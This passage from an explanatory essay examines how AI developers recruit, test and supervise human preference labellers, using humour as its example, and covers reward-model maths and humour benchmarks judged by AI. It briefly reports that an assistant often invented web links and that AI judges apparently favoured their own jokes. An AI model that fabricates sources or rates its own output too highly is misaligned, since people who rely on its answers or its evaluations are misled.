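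The instructions then give the example of a cat owner who has just bought a dog and asks how to introduce them. One sample reply says that the animals sound cute and asks for a description. Anthropic calls this friendly but indirect, since the model could start helping without a description. In another, the assistant recounts advice from its son Cody, an expert on the family's three cats and two dogs. The instructions tell workers to mark this reply down as dishonest, because an AI has no son or pets. A good reply advises introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe place to retreat to, and seeking professional help if there is serious trouble.

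The published excerpt does not mention jokes, so workers had to decide for themselves how to judge them. A remark about what the cat will probably think of the new arrival could count as friendliness, which the instructions require, or as chatter, which they discourage. The Cody rule is meant to stop the model from deceiving people, but a worker who took it literally would also reject absurd first-person anecdotes that nobody could believe, and much comic writing consists of those.

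Anthropic told workers to check factual claims and to be suspicious of web links, which the model often made up, but workers still frequently preferred replies containing links that did not work. Opening a link takes longer than judging whether a reply is friendly, so workers in a hurry will probably follow the instructions about tone and neglect the ones about accuracy.

Later criteria add little about humour. Chalkidis found that Alibaba's instructions for its Qwen 2.5 models covered conciseness and relevance as well as truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness and avoiding bias. Google named creativity as an aim for Gemini without explaining how to judge it. Chalkidis's summary of the qualities that developers try to promote in six model families includes politeness, positiveness and engagement, but not humour.

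### Supervision during the work

Developers continue to shape labellers' taste after hiring them. OpenAI answered questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing. Anthropic's researchers spoke to their core workers every day. This contact makes labels more consistent, but a researcher's reply about one joke can become a rule for everyone in the room.

Meta supervised its writers more closely. Content managers reviewed the written answers and could approve them, send them back with criticism, or edit them to improve structure and style as well as spelling. The training text could therefore reflect the manager's taste as well as the writer's, and writers would presumably stop including jokes if managers kept cutting them.

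Labellers who write humour well can also use that skill to edit replies. Anthropic let its Upwork freelancers rewrite one of the model's replies, then recorded the new version as better than the original. Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, according to Chalkidis, so some of its data ranked an edited answer first, the preferred answer second and the rejected answer third. When editing is allowed, a labeller who sees two weak versions of a joke can fix the timing of one, whereas an ordinary comparison would record only which was better.

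Developers make some decisions about tone after the labellers have finished. For Llama 3, Meta removed examples that used many emojis or apologised too much. This overrules any labeller who likes emojis, without telling them. It is unclear whether Meta filtered comparisons as well as written answers.

None of these checks would reliably catch a labeller who secretly used another chatbot to do the work. Meta's reviewers asked whether an answer fitted the conversation, followed the instructions, was free of writing errors and avoided forbidden content, and a competent chatbot can meet all four conditions. Labellers who cheat this way could even score higher on agreement, because two who consult the same chatbot will often make the same choice. This may not matter for a tax calculation, where a copied answer can still be correct, but a developer who pays for a person's sense of humour in a toast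 would get another model's instead. Anthropic's practice of reading whole conversations or a supervised writing test might have exposed the most obvious cases, but neither would show whether the labeller or a chatbot had picked the funnier of two replies.

### From generalists to specialists

As models improved, developers looked for labellers with knowledge the models lacked, as Nvidia did for the specialist subjects in HelpSteer3-Preference. The most public example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its labellers tutors and trains them to improve its chatbot, Grok.

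In September 2025, xAI had about 1,500 people on its data annotation team. It gave them a series of tests on a Thursday and dismissed at least 500 of them the following night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* reports that the tests were supposed to determine each annotator's future role. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that the dismissal email, sent on 12 September, promised to pay people until their contracts ended or 30 November at the latest. The company was eliminating most of its generalist roles and wanted more experts in fields such as medicine and finance.

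One of those tests, which was about taste, asked tutors to rank posts on X, Musk's social network, on a scale from "Weak" to "Banger" and to submit their favourite memes, according to Business Insider. None of the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described came as close to testing a sense of humour.

The kind of person such a test selects depends on how the company marks it. If xAI compared the rankings with its managers' favourites, it was choosing people who shared the managers' sense of humour, which in Coyne's terms makes them an extension of the designers. If it compared them with each post's likes, it was choosing people who could predict what users of X enjoy. Those users don't represent the people who talk to Grok, and a post may get thousands of likes because its readers already know the author and the quarrel. The memes are more like Anthropic's conversations, since they show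 a person's taste without requiring a correct answer.

Either way, tutors had good reason to give the answers they thought their employer wanted. Someone who suspects a test will decide their next role may not admit that they find the chief executive's favourite joke weak. The results would then show how well tutors understood the company's taste, which is useful only if the company wants to reproduce that taste.

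Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI had been trying since January to recruit accountants, finance experts and scientists, as well as comedians to improve Grok's humour, but had paused this hiring by 3 June. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the team still had hundreds of experts a few days later, when xAI put an engineer from the satellite-internet service Starlink in charge.

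Hiring a comedian as a labeller is different from hiring an accountant. An accountant can point out that Grok has misread a tax rule, and another accountant can confirm it. A comedian's qualification is a record of making audiences laugh. This record is better evidence of comic ability than a grammar score, but those audiences bought tickets to hear jokes, while a chatbot's users may only want help with an invoice. A comedian may also be bored by a pun that most users would enjoy. Experiments can test whether experts and ordinary people judge humour differently.

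xAI also differs from its rivals in hiring many of these people itself. Bloomberg notes that other developers typically rely on large numbers of contractors supplied by outside firms. An employer with its own tutors can test all of them in a day and choose whom to keep. A developer that buys labels from a supplier depends partly on the supplier's recruitment, and may know little about the people whose sense of humour it is buying.

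### What developers leave out

Outsiders know even less, and less information is available than before. Chalkidis read the public documentation for six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and asked ten questions about each, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers.

| Model family | Early disclosure about labellers | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
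| GPT (OpenAI) | About 40 contractors, selection criteria, demographics, written guidelines | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Selection method, demographics, excerpts from the guidelines | A statement that several outside platforms hire and manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Four tests with pass marks, but no headcount or demographics | Nothing on selection |
| Gemini (Google) | Attention to diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in some data work | Nothing further |
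| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Companies now prefer to write about reasoning and new abilities, may have changed little in how they collect human preferences, and increasingly use models to produce the data. Chalkidis also accuses them of "labor obfuscation", meaning that they hide the human work their products depend on.

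The growing use of AI-generated data partly excuses companies' limited disclosure, since a company that employs fewer labellers has less to disclose. But Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 still refers to workers who choose between the model's answers, and the public doesn't know how Anthropic's suppliers select them or what instructions they receive about jokes. The survey did not include Grok, whose maker is known to have tested its tutors on memes.

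Even the better-documented projects omit basic facts about their labellers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but never said how many labellers made them, how old they were or where they lived. These labellers probably had to pass the four tests, though Chalkidis points out that only people who wrote answers may have taken them. Meta's paper describes the tests as a way to select people for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests included ranking.

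## Does it matter who the labellers are, and what happens when they disagree?

Public datasets show that even careful labellers give different verdicts, so it matters that developers don't say who their labellers are. Age, gender and nationality explain less of this disagreement than a developer might hope. Standard training then magnifies the differences, because it can turn a modest majority preference among labellers into something the model does almost every time.

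### PRISM and Community Alignment

In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about their values or controversial subjects. Participants wrote an opening message, read up to four replies from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each person's ratings to a detailed survey of their background and opinions. All the participants spoke English and found the work through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

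Most people in the survey rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as very important in a model, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about the importance of creativity, the surveyed quality closest to humour.

The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only participants in the United States were counted, a small Llama model fell seven places among those in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. These models are now out of date, and some of the movement was probably chance, since even random samples of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Participants also raised different subjects, which may have affected the rankings because some models handled controversy better than everyday requests.

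The PRISM team then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the American public less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that did better with the public as a whole but worse with people who weren't white. No choice could have pleased most people, because even the most popular model, when shown beside three others, was an American participant's favourite at most 45% of the time.

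*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Meta, found that the replies on offer can matter as much as the people choosing between them. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants saw replies that expressed contrasting values, such as religious or secular comfort for a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all secular and favoured self-expression over security. Those replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

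This uniformity limits what a model can learn from labellers. Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by running the same prompt several times. When the researchers did this, only 15% of sets of four replies included one that expressed traditional values. They then asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", and the figure rose to 60%. In tests, fine-tuning on the ordinary sets barely moved a model towards a chosen set of values, while models fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original models in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so the tests don't show that people would notice the difference.

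The same problem could easily arise with jokes. If all four candidates are puns, a labeller who loves deadpan humour can only pick the pun they dislike least, and recruiting labellers from more countries won't help.

Meta's team used the varied sets to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so users can see how opinion was divided. This isn't possible with PRISM or Anthropic's 2022 data, which have only one labeller for each prompt.

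### What demographics predict

Balancing labellers for age, gender and country is a sensible response to these findings, but it captures only a small part of the variation in their labels. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in the labels for a text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

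A difference between groups can distort an average even when it is too small to predict one person's answer. Suppose the share of women who find a certain joke insulting is 5 percentage points higher than the share of men. Knowing that a labeller is a woman barely helps predict her answer, because personal differences are so much larger. Those personal differences tend to cancel out as a company adds labellers. But if half the users are women and the company hires only men, its estimate of the share of users who find the joke insulting will be 2.5 points too low, however many men it hires.

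Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked language models to predict the labels. Information about labellers' backgrounds hardly improved predictions for individuals, but it helped the models estimate what share of people would call a text offensive. The correlation with the true share rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when the models also reasoned about how each background might matter.

A labeller's past ratings predict how they will rate a text much better than their demographics do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a model to predict Americans' ratings of texts for qualities that included politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Giving the model each labeller's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it only an identification number, which let it learn each person's habits from their other ratings, improved them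 far more. Adding the demographic details to the number made no substantial difference.

The researchers then tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen, and demographic details barely helped. The earlier improvement had come mainly from labellers with a unique combination of characteristics. If only one labeller is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those details identify her, so the model learns her individual habits and can't reliably predict what another woman with the same profile would find polite.

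Some researchers report clear demographic effects, but whether these appear can depend on the method of analysis. Pei and Jurgens (2023) linked age, gender, race and education to ratings of offensiveness and politeness. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the offensiveness ratings, accounting for some people being habitually stricter than others, and found that none of the demographic characteristics had a clear effect of its own.

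They did find effects that depended on the text. Hateful words raised older labellers' ratings more than younger ones'. In another dataset, women seemed to react more strongly to slurs about prostitution. When the researchers split one dataset's labellers into two similar groups, only about half of such effects appeared in both, so developers shouldn't treat any single effect as a rule. Still, the findings suggest that demographic quotas are more useful for judging text about a particular group, such as jokes about women, than for judging matters of general taste, such as puns.

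Most of this work concerns offensive language, where people's identities and politics are obviously relevant. It doesn't establish how much demographics affect judgements of humour, which depend on the audience in other ways too.

### Professional writers and ordinary readers

Training in writing divides labellers more sharply than demographics do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates and students of leading American creative-writing programmes to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same. 28 of these trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

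When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the trained writers strongly preferred the writing quality of the human passages (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human), while the general readers preferred that of the AI passages (odds ratio 1.82). A developer that used these comparisons as preference data would push its model in opposite directions depending on which group it hired.

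In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers and trained writers gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and characters' inner lives. Trained writers also tended to reject passages that a detection program identified as AI writing, partly because of clichés. General readers did not mind these passages.

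The trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality compared with 0.08, but this doesn't show that their judgments were right. People who attended similar courses may have learned the same conventions, and these judges had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. The general readers' collective preference can still be meaningful despite their low agreement, because hundreds of people with different tastes can share a slight liking for prose that is easy to read.

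Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers in five earlier studies of fiction. They estimated which measurable features of a story best predicted each reader's ratings, then grouped readers with similar priorities. One group, mostly ordinary readers, put more weight on readability and varied vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, on how themes and emotions developed. But the experts and ordinary readers had mostly judged different stories on different questionnaires, which may explain some of the difference.

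The disagreement between the groups also depends on the quality of the passages they compare. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI passages. The predicted chance of choosing them for writing quality was 58% among trained writers and 70% among general readers. A developer may therefore not have to choose between two audiences if it can find answers that both like. If it can't, it should consider who will use the product. Novelists may be the right people to judge a tool for writing fiction, but their dislike of easy, familiar phrases could make them poor judges of cheerful reminders about household chores.

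### Ratings without a settled preference

Comparing two groups' tastes makes sense only if the labellers have tastes to compare, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that labellers always do. In the PRISM data, they found a participant who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another participant rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers think the first participant had no real opinion of the greeting. The second may have seen the neutral answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

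These are extreme examples. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice, and in about four-fifths of them the two scores were less than 15 points apart. PRISM's slider also did not show participants the number they had chosen, so they could not deliberately repeat it. But a difference of 15 points or more in about one pair in five matters when each prompt has only one labeller.

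When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent labellers, 18.6% of the majority verdicts flipped, though these verdicts concerned harm, not humour. Less consistent labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than more consistent ones did, so removing them made the verdicts stricter. The researchers see this as evidence that inconsistency distorts the average rather than only adding random error.

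Another explanation is that strict labellers find it easier to be consistent. A labeller who rates everything 100 or hates every joke will pass a consistency test perfectly, while one who weighs each case has more room to vary. A developer who kept only the most consistent labellers could therefore end up training a model's humour on the judgements of people who don't enjoy jokes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labellers this way would improve a reward model.

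Repeated questions are still useful because background and personality did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency in advance. With jokes, the developer should repeat comparisons rather than single ratings. A joke is seldom as funny the second time, so a lower rating may only mean that the labeller remembers the punchline. If both jokes in a pair are equally familiar, a changed choice is better evidence that the labeller had no firm preference.

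### How 62% becomes 99%

Even when every labeller has a stable preference, standard training can produce a model that doesn't reflect a large minority's taste. Suppose a user tells an assistant that their houseplant has died. The assistant can reply with a dry joke, "It did well for something you watered twice", or a pun about turning over a new leaf. Among the labellers, 60% like dry humour and choose the dry joke with probability 0.9. The other 40% choose it with probability 0.2.

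The developer pools all the labels, so the dry joke wins this share of comparisons:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The reward model needs scores that predict this 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

The dry joke therefore scores 0.49 more than the pun. If the pun scores 0, the dry joke scores 0.49.

Next, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

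average reward − β × KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is 0 if they haven't moved. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily training penalises this movement. The best possible model for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

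Suppose the starting model is equally likely to make either joke, and β is 0.1. After training, the odds in favour of the dry joke are:

exp(0.49 / 0.1) ≈ 134 to 1

The model now makes the dry joke about 99% of the time. The penalty is too small compared with the reward to prevent this. A model that always makes the dry joke gets a reward of 0.49 minus a penalty of 0.07, for a total of 0.42, while one that stays at 50% has no penalty but gets a reward of only about 0.25. Real training may stop before the model reaches 99%, but it pushes the model in that direction.

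If β were 1, the trained model would make the dry joke 62% of the time, as often as the labellers chose it. But the same penalty applies to everything else the model learns. If 95% of labellers rejected an insulting answer in favour of another, a model that started out equally likely to give either would still give the insulting one 5% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the mix of labellers. If only 40% liked dry humour, the dry joke would win 48% of comparisons, and the trained model would make it about 31% of the time. With ten times as many labellers in the original proportions, the model would still make the joke 99% of the time.

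### Other ways to handle disagreement

The table compares four policies on the same example, assuming that users share the labellers' tastes. "Satisfied" means that a user prefers the joke they received to the other one.

| Policy | How often the model makes the dry joke | Dry-humour group satisfied | Other group satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the labels, with β at 0.1 | 99% | 89% | 20% | 62% |
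| Match the labellers' choices | 62% | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| Do the best for the less satisfied group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each group its usual favourite | Always for one group, never for the other | 90% | 80% | 86% |

Matching the labellers' choices preserves both kinds of joke but satisfies fewer users than pooling does. The model chooses at random, so many people who like dry humour get the pun, and many who don't like it get the dry joke. Matching makes more sense when one user will see several jokes, or when the developer wants to measure opinion before deciding what to do.

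To match the labellers' choices, a developer must first keep the full distribution of labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend this for tasks in which people draw on their own beliefs and experience. They warn against using ever more detailed rules to force agreement. In one earlier project on television violence, researchers who focused on agreement ended up with consistent labels that few viewers would have recognised, with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll also reject treating every label as a valid opinion, since some are mistakes, and suggest running small pilot studies first to find confusing questions.

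The main drawback is that measuring a distribution takes many labels. If 62% of people prefer the dry joke in a pair, its share among ten labellers could easily fall anywhere between about 30% and 90%. With a hundred labellers, the range narrows to roughly 52–72%, but few developers will pay that many people to compare two jokes.

Labels may be more useful when labellers give reasons for them. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 papers on subjective labelling, recommends that labellers explain their choices and describe relevant experiences and beliefs. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons. If one labeller rejects the dry joke because it's unkind and another because they've heard it before, a developer might make the joke gentler to address the first complaint and write a new one to address the second. Written reasons take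 time, though, and people can't always say why something is funny.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer decide openly whose judgement should count. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) explains that the system learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new text, using the text itself, the labeller's identity and their demographic group. The developer then specifies who sits on the jury, for example that half the jurors are over sixty, and the system combines their predicted ratings into a verdict. A developer who thinks the 60–40 split was an accident of recruitment could give the two groups an equal number of seats without collecting new labels.

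This works only if the system has learned each juror's habits well. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that it couldn't reliably simulate a juror from a description such as "a retired woman with a degree", so the developer needs many labels from each person, kept in identifiable form. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) shows that this puts their privacy at risk. Labellers' answers to apparently harmless survey questions were enough to predict their race and gender much better than chance, even if nobody had asked for either.

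A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group. In the houseplant example, the dry-humour group's model would score the dry joke 2.20 above the pun, and the other group's would score it 1.39 below. This shows the minority's taste, but the developer still has to choose a rule for using the two scores. Averaging them, weighted by group size, gives the dry joke a lead of 0.76, compared with 0.49 from pooling, because the majority's preference is stronger as well as more common.

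A developer could instead do its best for whichever group is less satisfied. In this example, the model would make each joke half the time and satisfy 50% of each group. That is much fairer to the minority than pooling, but the share of all users who get the joke they would have chosen falls from 62% to 50%. Separate models also leave less data to train each one, and they help only when people in a group share a taste. Grouping labellers by their past choices would probably work better than grouping them by age or gender.

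Personalisation has the best result in the table because each user gets the joke they are more likely to prefer. It raises satisfaction from 62% to 86%, but only if the assistant knows which group a user belongs to. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes learning a written description of a person's values from examples of their ratings. A chatbot usually has to rely on what a user has said in earlier conversations, which is much less reliable.

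Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how well models infer users' traits from real conversations and identify which ones are relevant to a new request. The models often inferred too much from little evidence. One, for example, concluded that a user was learning French because they had asked for a single translation. Models also rated 40–60% of the traits as relevant, while human judges rated only about 20% as relevant. An assistant that made the same mistakes with humour might remember one sarcastic remark and answer every later question with sarcasm.

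Even when the models received only traits that people had judged relevant, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than ordinary ones. Personalised answers from recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only slightly better on average than the same models' ordinary answers. The judges were three paid labellers, not the users themselves, so they may have missed touches that a particular user would have enjoyed. Some errors were easy to correct. In a small test, a program that checked the traits and sent doubtful ones back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%.

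Judging the finished answer was harder to automate. The researchers trained reward models to predict how much people would like a personalised answer, but the predictions correlated at only about 0.3 with the human ratings. A developer who used such a model to train personalised humour would be relying on a poor guide to what users enjoy. Letting users choose a personality from a menu avoids some of the guesswork, but a user who picks "funny" still hasn't said whether they like dry jokes or puns.

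## Can humour be labelled well enough to train on?

There are many records of what people have found funny, but each comes from one audience judging one kind of joke. In 2026, several researchers turned such records into training data or automatic scores. They did best with short written jokes for readers whose taste they could sample, and much worse with humour that arises in conversation.

### Where the labels come from

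| Signal | Whose taste it records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on jokes posted to Reddit | Users of a joke forum | Jokes that more people see collect more votes |
| Ratings in the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest | Readers who choose to rate captions online | Captions compete only with others for the same drawing, so it is easier to rank highly in a weak week |
| Votes on Oogiri, a Japanese game of giving funny answers to a prompt | Players and fans of the game | Fans may favour answers in the game's usual style |
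| Pairwise arenas, where people pick the funnier of two jokes | Visitors to a website, or people the organisers recruit | One of two bad jokes has to win, unless visitors can reject both |
| Laughter from a live audience | People who came to hear comedy | Delivery matters, and people laugh because others are laughing |

Every joke in these records was meant for a particular audience, as were the posts that xAI asked its tutors to rank. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humour, sarcasm and similar effects, attributes differences in interpretation to people's knowledge, experience, culture, emotional state and reasoning ability. A vote total doesn't show any of these, or what people wanted when they read the joke. Readers of a caption contest want to be amused, while someone fixing a spreadsheet mainly wants it fixed, but may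 enjoy a passing remark that would do badly in a contest.

### A contest judged by people

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language software, held its first joke-writing contest, MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), in 2026. Systems wrote jokes about news headlines or jokes containing certain words, in English, Spanish or Chinese. People compared the entries two at a time.

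The system that came first in English and Chinese, and second in Spanish, relied on choosing jokes well. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), who built it, argue that current models can easily write many plausible jokes, but that it is hard to predict which one an audience will like. They also wanted variety, which earlier work had found lacking. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes, and over 90% were repeats of the same 25. Tikhonov and Ivanov therefore had three newer models brainstorm associations with each prompt and combine them into jokes, until they had 50 candidates.

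They built a model of the audience to choose among the 50. They took pairs of jokes that people had already compared and used a language model to list seven to ten differences between the jokes in each pair. This produced thousands of short descriptions, which they reduced to 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. For each new pair, a language model labels which joke has more of each feature. A simple formula, fitted to people's past choices, then weighs the features to predict which joke people will choose.

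The researchers fitted this formula separately to Reddit votes, to the choices of paid assessors, and to the choices of visitors to their website, Humor Arena, who had made 2,543 comparisons of AI-written one-liners. They tested each version on all three audiences. The table shows how often each version predicted the joke people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Formula fitted to | Reddit votes | Paid assessors | Humor Arena |
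|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The formula fitted to Reddit votes predicted new Reddit votes well but was useless for the other two audiences. A developer who tested it only on Reddit jokes would not notice this failure. The other versions worked better on audiences they weren't fitted to, and a few features, such as a clear punchline, mattered in every dataset. The 77% for Humor Arena is somewhat inflated because it excludes comparisons in which visitors called both jokes good or both bad.

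They also asked a language model directly which of two jokes was better. It matched people's choices only 32–41% of the time, which they present as a reason to prefer their formula. But if the model always chose one of the jokes, reversing its answers would turn 32% into 68%, which beats the 64% their formula achieved with the same assessors. The model may often have declined to choose, in which case the comparison is unfair.

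Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to learn the contest judges' taste from a trial round, but the rules made this impossible, so they used Humor Arena's visitors as a substitute. Their English entry earned a rating of 1,041. If the average entry was rated 1,000, as is usual in such systems, theirs would win about 56% of comparisons with an average rival. The result doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the selection, because rivals had also written different jokes. A more direct test would compare the chosen joke with a random one from the same 50.

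### A league table with AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used an AI judge to rank nine models on joke writing. The models wrote jokes for 300 SemEval headlines and 400 other prompts, and the judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 25,200 comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra had first tried several judges and scoring methods, and concluded that "no LLM judge reliably evaluates humor by default".

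Scoring jokes out of 100 worked badly. For a headline about whether body wipes work, the judge gave 15 jokes only six different scores. Two rambling jokes of more than 160 words shared the top score of 87, while a shorter pun about experts who "weigh in" tied for last with 62. The researchers then had the judge rate four qualities separately and combined the ratings, but 88.5% of jokes scored exactly 70.

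Comparing two jokes at a time worked better, though some models seemed to favour their own jokes when judging. In a small test on five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each preferred their own joke 87.5% of the time. The evidence of bias is much stronger for Gemini, which won only 63% of its comparisons on SemEval headlines when Llama 3.3 was the judge. GPT-5 won 84%, so its preference for its own jokes may have been roughly accurate.

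In the final version, Llama 3.3 had to name the winner of each comparison and the features that made each joke win or lose. A second judge, Qwen 2.5, repeated all the comparisons. The two judges picked the same winner 82.9% of the time. On each set of prompts, they ordered only two of the 36 pairs of models differently.

AI judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people, so Ajayi and Mitra also had three people compare 90 pairs of jokes, chosen so that both jokes in each pair were funny. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 with Llama as an additional judge, so Llama seemed to agree with them as well as a fourth person would.

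These figures probably overstate the agreement. Two people choosing between two jokes at random would agree 50% of the time, but the researchers say they recorded each choice as the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. Two names drawn at random from nine match only about one time in nine, so a calculation based on names corrects far too little for chance. If they calculated alpha this way, a value of 0.416 means that two people picked the same joke only about half the time. Llama would then have agreed with people as well as they agreed with one another, but choosing at random would have produced the same result.

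The league table may still be roughly right, because random errors on single jokes cancel out over hundreds of prompts. A consistent bias would remain, and a model trained on the judge's choices would learn it.

### Training on a judge's favourites

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a model on such choices. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 SemEval prompts, in the style of six comic characters, including a neurotic, a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 ranked the jokes, and the researchers fine-tuned their model, which was a tenth of Llama's size, on the ten it ranked highest for each prompt.

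The small model came third out of 15 on the 400 varied prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the judge was again Llama, which had chosen the jokes the model was trained on. Qwen 2.5, which hadn't chosen those jokes, also rated the model highly. It wasn't fully independent either, since a smaller Qwen model had written 45% of them.

More elaborate training didn't help. The researchers made 6,000 pairs from Llama's most and least favoured jokes and trained the model directly on these preferences, but its rating barely changed. They also trained versions to plan each joke before writing it, but most of these ranked lower, apparently because they tended to explain the joke.

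Three volunteers then compared 60 pairs of jokes. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, while three people tossing coins would all agree on 25%. Llama matched the volunteers' consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). If every choice was between two jokes, a judge who guessed would do at least this well about one time in eight, so the result is not "well above chance", as Ajayi and Mitra describe it. They also report an alpha of 0.412 for the volunteers and the judge together. Their percentages are consistent with that figure only if the calculation assumed chance agreement of about 20%, which suggests it had the same flaw as the calculation in *HumorRank*.

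The researchers also fine-tuned the model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. At that rating, it would win only about 8% of comparisons with the previous version. The researchers suggest that stand-up depends on live delivery and works less well in writing. The jokes' age may also have contributed, since they came from a collection of topical humour that Eli had labelled "expired", and some probably relied on forgotten news. Another possible cause is that Llama had picked all the model's earlier training jokes but none of Eli's.

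This experiment tested a comedian as a writer, so it provides little evidence on whether comedians make good labellers. Trained writers and general readers often preferred different passages of prose, and comedians may differ from a chatbot's users in the same way. A developer could test this by having comedians and ordinary users judge the same pairs of jokes, then checking whose choices better predict what a new group of users enjoys.

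### A reward for banter

SemEval's readers expected a joke, whereas Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, wanted a model that could be good-humoured during ordinary work. Such a model would notice an absurd detail, respond well to teasing or turn someone's frustration into a joke while still doing the task.

The model being trained talked with a partner model about office chores, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. At scheduled moments, the partner would tease, joke, complain, swear or point out something odd. The model in training had instructions to reply naturally in one or two sentences, but no instructions to be funny.

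A third model, the audience, took the place of human raters. It read the conversation and predicted what the partner would say next, and a reply received a higher reward if this prediction was likely to begin with laughter. Training also rewarded the model for staying on topic and not repeating itself, and penalised it for using Chinese characters or putting text between asterisks, as in a stage direction.

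Larson called the laughter part of the score "taste" and calculated it for each reply like this:

taste = (L + 18.4) / 18.4

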